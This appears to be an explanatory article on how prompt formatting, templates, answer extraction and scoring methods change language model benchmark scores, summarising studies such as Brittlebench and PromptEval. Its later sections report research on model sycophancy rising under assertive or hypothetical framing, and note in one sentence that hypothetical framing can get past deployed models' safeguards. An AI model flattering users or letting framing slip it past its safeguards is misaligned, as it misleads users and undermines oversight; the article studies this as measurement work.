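# How prompt structure changes what a language model evaluation measures

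## What a benchmark score measures and where the prompt enters

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Evaluators measure what such a model can do with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually with an agreed answer to each, and the score that developers publish is most often the share of items the model got right. It is easy to read that number as a property of the model alone, but a procedure with many settings produces it. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the procedure as a chain of functions:

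S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the dataset, P is the prompt specification that turns each item into text, and I is the inference procedure that runs the model m on that text. E extracts an answer from the output and scores it, and A combines the results into the final score S. Changing any of these five parts can change S even when the model stays the same. The prompt enters at P but also affects later steps, because the wording of a question shapes the reply that the scoring code reads.

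### Base and chat models, open and closed models

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Given only an exam question, a base model may well write another question instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Evaluators therefore often put a few solved questions before the real one. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that a base model can have trouble inferring the intended task from a short prompt, and that solved examples remove the ambiguity.

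Most people use instruction-tuned chat models, which developers make by training a base model further on conversations and on instructions paired with good responses. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The model receives the conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Even chat models built from the same base model can use different markers.

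Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model ("open" for short) and run it; Llama, Qwen and Gemma are well-known families. A closed model, such as Claude, is available only through its developer's product or programming interface (API), and the developer's servers handle the setup. Evaluators who run an open model on their own computers have to get the message markers, the numerical precision and the inference software right, and a mistake there can weaken the model without any error message. *Best Practice* (2026) lists chat template errors among the causes of such degraded models and adds that commercial hosts can have the same problem. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an official body whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

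### One question from start to finish

A test item might ask which planet has the shortest year and offer four options: (A) Venus, (B) Mars, (C) Mercury, and (D) Earth. A model that reliably names Mercury in ordinary conversation can still lose the point at any stage of the evaluation.

The test item comes with an answer key. If the dataset's creators recorded the wrong answer, a correct reply scores zero. Keys also go out of date in fast-moving subjects such as computer security, where Berriche and colleagues call for explicit checks of the labels.

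Next the evaluator wraps the item in a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question. A simple template might open with "Answer the following question", list the options and close with "Answer:". This template doesn't specify that the answer should be a letter, so "Mercury" is a valid reply, but scoring code that accepts only A, B, C or D will reject it.

For a chat model, a second wrapper goes around the first. The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source evaluation tool, distinguishes the prompt format, which sets out the question and choices, from the chat template, which adds the markers of the model's conversation structure. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a common way of applying the template, in which the pipeline passes the whole prompt as a single user message and then adds the marker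 that opens the model's reply. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, some models continue writing the user's message. Given the planet question, for example, a model might add an option E instead of answering.

Then the model generates its reply, under settings the evaluator chooses. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes picks a less probable one. Many models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can often switch this on or off. A length limit caps the number of tokens in the reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) explains that the reasoning can use up the whole limit before the answer begins. A model that works through the orbits of all four planets may run out of tokens before it finishes, and the scoring code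 then records a failure.

Answer extraction is the step that finds the final answer in the text. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical set of patterns. The code looks for phrases such as "The answer is (A)", then falls back on the first isolated letter in the final sentence, and it counts the item as wrong if it finds no clear answer. If a reply ends, "Unlike A, planet C completes its orbit in 88 days," the fallback rule picks A (Venus) instead of C. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model, with instructions to report the choice and not to solve the question. That model has separate labels for replies with no clear answer and replies with several conflicting answers, which at least distinguishes unreadable replies from wrong ones.

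Scoring compares the extracted answer with the key. This is very easy for a single letter, though a literal comparison will still fail if the extractor returns the option's text, "Mercury", instead of its letter, "C". Numbers are harder to compare. Verma points out that 18, $18 and 18.0 can all express the same correct answer, but a character-by-character comparison accepts only one of them. When answers run to paragraphs, evaluators often use another language model to grade them, and this model judge introduces errors of its own.

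How much deviation from the required format to tolerate depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* uses both a strict and a lenient reading of each reply. The strict reading produces the benchmark score. The lenient one is used only to find out why a reply failed, and a right answer recovered that way never replaces the official result. This is sensible if a product needs the exact format, but the strict score is a poor measure of whether the model knows any astronomy, because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure.

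Averaging the item results into one number also involves choices. An evaluator can count unreadable replies as wrong or leave them out of the total, and may call either result "accuracy". For tasks with several prompt templates, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compares the mean score across templates with the maximum. If one template never asks for a letter, the model's replies of "Mercury" lower the mean but not the maximum. The same paper distinguishes an average over all tasks from one that first averages within categories such as reading comprehension, so that a category with many tasks does not dominate. None of these scores shows why the model lost a point. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) write in *Brittlebench* that a single accuracy number from one fixed prompt mixes the difficulty of the items with the model's sensitivity to their surface form.

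### Generated answers and option probabilities

Evaluators can also score a model without having it write a reply. Before producing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can compare the answer options directly. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses the simplest version of this method, in which the evaluator reads the model's values for A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt, converts them into probabilities, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

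The options can also be words or whole sentences. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) then scores an option y, made up of ℓ tokens, by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities after the prompt x:

L(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1})

The option with the highest total wins. Each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one, so longer options tend to score lower, a bias that the research group EleutherAI describes. The usual correction divides L by ℓ. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has a single token with probability 0.3. Their totals, in natural logarithms, are −1.39 and −1.20, so the short option wins. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −1.20, so the long option wins. A weakness of this correction is that models split text into tokens differently, so the same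 option can have a different length for each model.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters avoids errors in extracting an answer from generated text, but it requires the answer to be at the position the evaluator scores. A chat model that is about to write "The answer is C" gives most of its probability at the first position to the word "The", so the comparison between the four letters depends on the small probabilities that remain. Verma treats such a mismatch between chat template and scored position as a fault in the measurement that reveals little about the model's knowledge.

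Access to token probabilities is the other obstacle. An evaluator who runs an open model locally can read all of them. Access has shrunk for closed models, as *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) documents. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens per position, down from twenty with GPT-4o. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* page, tasks that depend on option probabilities also run only on interfaces that accept raw text, not on those that accept chat messages. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests asking a closed model the same question many times and estimating the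 probabilities from its replies, which costs far more than reading them once.

Some benchmarks therefore use both methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open models by option probabilities and closed models by the text they generate. A difference in scores between the two groups then reflects the scoring method as well as the models.

### Capability, elicitation and instruction following

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a behaviour that a model shows consistently. The model's average score across a range of questions and prompts must stay clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A run with one template uses only one way of prompting from that range. A single failed item shows even less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause could be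 ambiguous wording, an unstable generation or a parsing error.

The same definition separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or steering the model can bring out, from absent ones, which would require further training. In practice, an evaluator who has not found a prompt that works cannot easily tell whether one exists.

Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes methods such as writing prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, giving it a Python interpreter or internet access, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score in a given set-up and the score that better elicitation would produce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,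 Evaluation and Science says the right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test, so an evaluation of a customer service product should resemble ordinary use. It also warns against tuning prompts on the same items used for the final score, which can make a model look better than it is.

Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks about the form and content of the answer, which a model can do without getting the answer right, and vice versa. For example, a prompt might ask for an analysis of storing passwords as plain text, under the headings Risk, Evidence and Recommendation. One model correctly writes, but without headings, that anyone who steals the database can read every password and that the company should store salted hashes instead. Another includes all three headings but writes under each only that there are important factors to consider. A program that checks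 for headings passes only the second response, even though it contains no analysis.

Checks of that kind became a standard tool with IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023). IFEval has 541 prompts and covers 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The program tests compliance, not the quality of the answer. A naive text match can misjudge even compliance, since it would fail a reply that puts the required closing phrase in bold.

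### Why the distinction matters for safety and policy

Safety institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. If the prompt template doesn't suit the model or the length limit cuts its answers short, the model scores low and the report is reassuring, even though a user with a better prompt or better tools could still draw on the ability. The AI Security Institute gives this as a main reason for its elicitation work, without which testers may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get a model to do. The mistake is particularly hard to correct with an open model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

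According to Berriche and colleagues, organisations often choose specialised cybersecurity models by leaderboard rank, which can depend as much on the evaluation pipeline as on skill in the field. A buyer therefore risks paying for a model whose replies happened to suit the extraction code. Governments also buy AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, the US agency NIST expects sound evaluation practice to inform procurement decisions. NIST also reports an agreement under which its AI centre will support the evaluation of systems that federal agencies buy.

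The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A regulator cannot reproduce a score if the evaluator publishes it without the prompt template and the rule for extracting answers.

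## How wording and formatting change scores

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the prompt changes but the task and the correct answer do not. An early measurement appeared in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi et al., 2023), which introduced FormatSpread, a method that samples plausible formats for a task and reports the range of scores. Changes to details such as capital letters, spaces and separators moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan et al., 2024) examined the wording of instructions, using 20 models and 39 tasks. On one task, a model came first under one instruction and ninth under a paraphrase. Nearly all the models in these two studies were open, and all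 of them are now old. Researchers have since tested newer models, including closed ones, checked more carefully that rewording preserves the meaning, and started to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the items. Typical effects in the later work are well below 76 points, which was the most extreme case among many, but they can still change which model comes first.

### One character between solved examples

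Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested how the character separating the examples in a prompt affects scores. Each prompt put several solved questions before the real one, and they tried 30 characters as the separator between those examples, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign, while keeping everything else the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 16 points on MMLU, and its gap on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B model.

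The closed model GPT-4o had the widest spread of scores on MMLU, from 79% with "@" as the separator to 33% with "?". Its average over the 30 separators was 69%, so most of them did far less harm than "?". The effect also depends on the test. Qwen2.5 7B's score varied by less than 2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Su and colleagues reduced the loss by adding a line to the prompt that named the separator. Averaged over all separators, this raised Qwen2.5 7B from 50% to 64% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 58% on CommonsenseQA. The added line contained no information about the subjects being tested, so at least part of the loss must have come from difficulty separating one example from the next. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with varied separators didn't help, possibly because that data contained no solved examples.

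### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. They used a Llama model to rewrite the items of three benchmarks in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive, after a parser identified which changes the sentence allowed. They then tested 23 open and closed models on the originals and both rewritten versions.

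Replacing words with synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. The two drops were closer on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, at 3.4 and 2.7 points. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with free-text answers, they were 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50.

The 7.7 points probably overstate the effect of wording alone. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the theory's established name. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student could fail the new version too, because recognising the term is part of what the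 item tests. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve specialist terms, but it evidently didn't always do so.

Rankings on MMLU hardly changed. Kostić and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. τ was 0.98 between the original and the synonym version. A change that lowers every model's score by about the same amount preserves the ranking, even when all the scores are wrong. τ was lower on SQuAD and AMEGA, between 0.87 and 0.93, and some models moved four or five places.

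The same study found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but the smallest model scored only 13% and had almost nothing to lose. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern by score in *The Wording Effect*, where they reworded problems from three benchmarks for eight open models. In all twelve cases where a model originally scored above 60%, rewording broke more answers than it fixed. Below 60%, it broke more than it fixed in half the cases and fixed more than it broke in the other half. On SQuAD and AMEGA, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost less.

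How a test is set up can matter more than any of these edits. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63% on the original MMLU questions in the study by Kostić and colleagues, who gave it no solved examples. In the separator study, the same model scored no higher than 52% with any separator. Su and colleagues pasted the examples and the question into a single user message and did not aim for each model's best score.

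### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, covers more kinds of change than the earlier studies and applies them to both closed and open models. It sorts the changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, missing function words such as "of", extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
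- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the question with new words, a new sentence structure, or no particular rule.

The closed models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluation pipelines use to save computation, so it might score higher with more reasoning. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst change in each group. Each figure is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

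| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

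Word-level changes lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and scale made only a modest difference. By default, though, each word has a 50% chance of a typo. Few users write like that, so this column is closer to a stress test than to a forecast of ordinary use.

Padding the prompt lowered the open models' scores much more than the closed models', which matters for any comparison between the two groups. Quotation marks caused most of the drop. Adding five at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen 3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, while adding five spaces made no difference.

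Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores. Three annotators rated a sample of GPT-4o's paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points. The contrast supports the suspicion that lost terminology explains much of that larger drop. Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language.

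Unlike the other models, GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under nearly every mild change, including extra spaces around punctuation, but almost nothing under padding. Such similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause other than the particular wording, but the published results don't identify one. These figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the results varied widely between them. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss under paraphrasing ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

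They also checked whether the questions were still answerable after their changes. A model judge reviewed 2,400 altered items from the four riskiest word-level changes and found five that had lost necessary information. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. This is stronger evidence that the task stayed the same than most studies in this area offer. Thakur and colleagues, for instance, checked their rewordings with language models but without a human check.

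A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between models with nearly equal scores, so the size of the reshuffling also matters. Romanou and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without solved examples, most changes gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, which means more reshuffling than one such swap. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67, and padding with line breaks gave 0.63. A buyer choosing between two models a point apart should therefore not rely on one prompt. A 20-point gap, such as the one between Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, is much safer to rely on.

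Real prompts can contain several flaws at once. When Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B on MMLU with pairs of prompt changes, scores fell by up to about 45 points, far more than with either change alone. The result also depended on which change came first.

### Separating the prompt from the difficulty of the item

Brittlebench separates the difficulty of the items from the effect of the wording by running every item under every version of the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all items and prompts then splits into two parts:

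Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the items' average scores, and it is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. V_prompt is the variance of an item's score across prompts, averaged over the items. It is zero if changing the prompt never changes whether an answer is right. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the prompt's share of the total variance, V_prompt / Var(Y).

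Suppose a model answers four items under four prompts each:

| Item | Correct under | Average score p | Variance within the item, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 prompts | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 prompts | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 prompts | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 prompts | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The last column averages 0.109, which is V_prompt. The overall average score is 0.5625, and the mean squared distance of the four item averages from it is 0.137, which is V_item. V_prompt and V_item add up to 0.246, so brittleness is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

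On the real data, brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the closed ones. It also varied by benchmark. Prompt effects made up over half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while difficulty accounted for more of the variance on the other four.

A model can have a high brittleness percentage without a large fall in its score. If it answers nine of ten items correctly under all four prompts and the tenth under only two, its score stays between 90% and 100%, but its brittleness is 53% because there is so little other variation. Flips can also cancel out, as when a new prompt makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, so that V_prompt grows while the score stays the same. The percentage also depends on which prompt changes are chosen, so two models are comparable only if they were tested with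 the same changes.

The most serious limitation is that the formula counts random variation as an effect of the prompt. A model that guesses on an item will be right under some prompts and wrong under others. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they cannot separate prompt effects from sampling noise, and they describe V_prompt as an upper bound. Their full derivation has a third term for differences between runs of the same prompt, which an evaluator can estimate only by repeating runs.

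### Why models are sensitive

Nobody has a complete explanation, but researchers have tested several partial ones.

Su and colleagues studied attention, which is how a model weighs earlier parts of the text when it processes a new token. In their task, the model had to look up one key in a small dictionary in the prompt. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator between examples. The attention score of the correct key was 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces, a statistically significant difference. A good separator therefore seems to help the model find the relevant part of the prompt. The evidence covers only one model, one artificial task and two separators, and it does not explain why training made the line break work better.

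*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models do consistently worse on valid instructions phrased in ways they did not see in training. The same edit can also help one model and hurt another, perhaps because developers use different training data. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter, one Flan-T5 model lost 28 points on average, and a larger Flan-T5 model gained 46.

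Models were also unsure of some answers before the rewording. Thakur and colleagues used the average probability of the tokens in a model's original answer as a rough measure of its confidence. Rewording made 38% of the correct answers wrong in the low-confidence group and 19% in the high-confidence group, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the sensitivity.

Romanou and colleagues found a more mechanical cause of lower scores in code generation, where models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their own code. The spaces split variable and function names, so the program no longer ran even where its logic was right. On HumanEval, where a model completes a short program, word-level changes to the prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 48% to 2%. That low score is therefore poor evidence of how well the model can program. Romanou and colleagues also checked whether the changes preserved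 meaning, but only on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning in writing before answering only slightly reduced the effect of three word-level changes on Claude Opus 4.5. It raised accuracy on the unaltered questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and shrank the drop caused by the changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points, about 15%. A larger reduction would be expected if the model simply processed the damaged questions too briefly. A model judge also gave slightly lower marks to the reasoning when the prompt contained errors, which fits the researchers' view that reasoning protects the answer only if the reasoning itself stays intact. The comparison left out items from which the code could not extract an answer, so it provides little evidence about how much apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring method.

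### How many prompts a score needs

The number of prompts needed to estimate a model's average score over reasonable prompts depends on how much its scores vary between them. If the standard deviation between prompts is s points, the average over k randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of about s/√k. In the separator study, s was 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, so the score from a single random separator is typically off by nearly 4 points, and averaging over 14 separators reduces the error to about 1 point. For GPT-4o, s was 8.8 points, and the same precision would take more than 70 separators. Distinguishing two models that differ by 10 points takes far fewer prompts than distinguishing two that differ by 1 point.

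Finding the problems a model answers unreliably takes more rewordings than a quick check would use. Thakur and colleagues found that answers to about two thirds of their problems changed between right and wrong under at least one rewording. A single randomly chosen rewording exposed 30% of those problems, five exposed 74%, and ten exposed 93%.

Testing a hundred prompts on a whole benchmark sounds expensive, but Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, showed that an evaluator can estimate the results from a small fraction of the runs. Their method, PromptEval, borrows from the theory behind school examinations, where different pupils may sit different questions. In its simplest form it gives each prompt template i a number θᵢ for how well it works and each item j a number βⱼ for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is then

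P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer on an item with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder item with β = 2. The evaluator runs a sample of template and item pairs, chosen so that each template and each item appears about equally often, and fits θ and β to the results. The evaluator then uses the formula to predict the results for the remaining pairs. Averaging the observed and predicted results for each template gives its estimated score. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, such as its punctuation, to predict how well it works.

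On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates for 100 templates with about as many model runs as testing two templates in full. The middle of the distribution is easy to estimate, but the extremes need more runs. The simple formula also assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can miss a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the scores varied relatively little, and Llama 3 70B ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points, so a stable average doesn't mean that the score for law or chemistry is stable. The researchers found no set of templates that suited all models, so picking one "good" template for every model doesn't solve the problem.

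### Mean, best and worst prompt

Once an evaluator has results from many prompts, the choice of summary depends on who will use the number. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best prompt's score to a developer who will build one fixed template into a product, since that developer can search for wording that suits the model. For a company presenting a new model they recommend the average, which shows how the model copes with wording that nobody has tuned. Their combined score is for platforms with many uses:

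combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

Suppose model A scores 90% with its best prompt and 60% on average, while model B scores 80% and 75%. A has the higher best score, but B has the higher average and the higher combined score (0.76 against 0.63). On one benchmark in Mizrahi and colleagues' data, Llama-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best prompt, but had lower averages because they scored very low on many paraphrases.

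A model's score with its worst prompt matters when users write their own prompts and failures have serious consequences. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 test in which the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its score with the best one. For dangerous abilities, the score with the best prompt matters more, because a malicious user can search for that prompt too.

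The highest and lowest scores move further apart as the number of prompts grows. If 200 templates each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 items, chance alone will typically put the best at about 64% and the worst at about 36%. This is why Mizrahi and colleagues tell developers to confirm the winning prompt on fresh items. Maia Polo and colleagues prefer quantiles, which are less affected by a single unusual result. The 95% quantile, the score that only one template in twenty exceeds, represents what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The median represents typical performance, and the 5% quantile represents what a user with no skill in writing prompts would get.

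"Best" and "worst" can also be defined problem by problem, which gives much wider ranges. Thakur and colleagues count a problem in the worst case only if the model solves it under every wording, and in the best case if it solves it under any. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, scored 93% on the original wording of a set of school maths problems, with a worst case of 38% and a best case of 99%. The 38% is the share of problems the model solved under every wording, not its score on any one wording, and it can fall but not rise as the researchers add rewordings. Reports need to state which definition they use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends also reporting the exact template, the generation settings, the order of items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them.

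### Alignment evaluations and repeated controls

Alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, for example whether it lies or flatters, and a change of wording can make the same model appear to behave differently. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's claim, on questions about African-language content. Phrasing the claim assertively raised agreement by 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on which of three wordings the prompt used. The finding that assertiveness increases sycophancy looks fairly solid because agreement rose with all three, but the average increase of 30.4 points depends on which wordings were tested. In a further test in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen 3 8B chose the target answer in 71% of replies with one wording and 4% with a paraphrase.

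These differences mean little until the evaluator knows how much the model's results vary when the prompt stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes between rerunning one template, which checks whether the result is repeatable, and changing the wording, which checks whether the measurement is robust. In mid-2026, trainees on an AI safety course combined both tests in a five-day project. They tested 14 models on three evaluations, covering honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, and had a language model write 26 variations of each prompt. Some variations changed only formatting or added typos, and others changed the tone or framing. The trainees ran every original prompt 20 times as a control and every variation four times.

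The repeated controls show how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. If a model's sycophancy score differs by 0.10 on average between runs of the same prompt, an average difference of 0.12 after rewording means the wording added very little, while 0.30 means it had a clear effect. In the sycophancy evaluation, nearly all the models' scores changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. Most models showed the same pattern for honesty and persuasion, but the evidence was weaker.

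Beyond that, the results were inconsistent. The trainees had expected the scores of more capable models to vary less, and changes of tone or framing to matter more than typos, but the data supported neither idea. A variation that made one model look worse often had no effect on another or made it look better. The study was limited in what it could detect because each evaluation had only two or three original prompts and many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change.

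Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. With 26 variations and three evaluations, there were 78 comparisons to choose from, and about four would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test by chance. The trainees said they were wary of having picked out a single result, but they found it credible because earlier work had reported that hypothetical framing can get past the safeguards of deployed models.

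## How the scoring method adds to or hides the effect of the prompt

A new prompt can lower a score because the model gets more questions wrong, or because it gives the same answers in a form that the scoring code misreads, such as "Mercury" instead of "C". Comparing several scoring methods on the same prompts can separate these two effects, unlike comparing scores across prompts.

### The case that scoring causes most of the sensitivity

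In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They ran four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three closed models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, in the option labels and the required answer format.

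Hua and colleagues first used a conventional scoring method for each type of benchmark:

- On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared the probabilities of the answer options.
- On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they measured how many words the reply shared with the reference answer. "Fifty years" earned half marks when the reference was "50 years".
- On MATH, a set of competition problems, a parser found the final expression and algebra software checked whether it was equivalent to the reference.

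They then used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the final answer matched the reference. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions and had no conventional scoring method, so only the judge scored it.

To see how stable the rankings were, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of templates. The table gives the averages for the four open models.

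| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Individual scores also varied less with the judge. With option probabilities, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates and fell as low as 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The 25% was therefore a scoring failure, since the model's written answers were mostly correct under every template.

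Differences between the templates may explain this result. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates required a phrase such as "The answer is" before the choice, and four numbered the options instead of lettering them. When answers were scored by option probabilities, switching from letters to numbers could reverse the ranking of all four open models on ARC-Challenge. A likely reason is the mismatch Verma describes, in which the evaluator reads the probabilities at a position where the model was about to write something other than its choice.

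When Hua and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, from 2023, using the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 2. Newer models therefore don't explain the steadier scores. The result also casts some doubt on early reports of extreme prompt sensitivity, which often came from models of Llama 2's generation.

A judge that makes the same mistakes every time would also look stable, so the researchers checked it against people. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The judge and the students' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.92 overall and 0.98 on GPQA. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students didn't agree with one another much better there. On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge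 gave nearly the same results as using Gemini.

### What the judge does not remove

Rankings on GPQA remained unstable even with the judge. Their average correlation was 0.50. Among four models, swapping first with second and third with fourth gives a correlation of 0.6, so the rankings changed even more than that on average, though closely matched models would change places easily.

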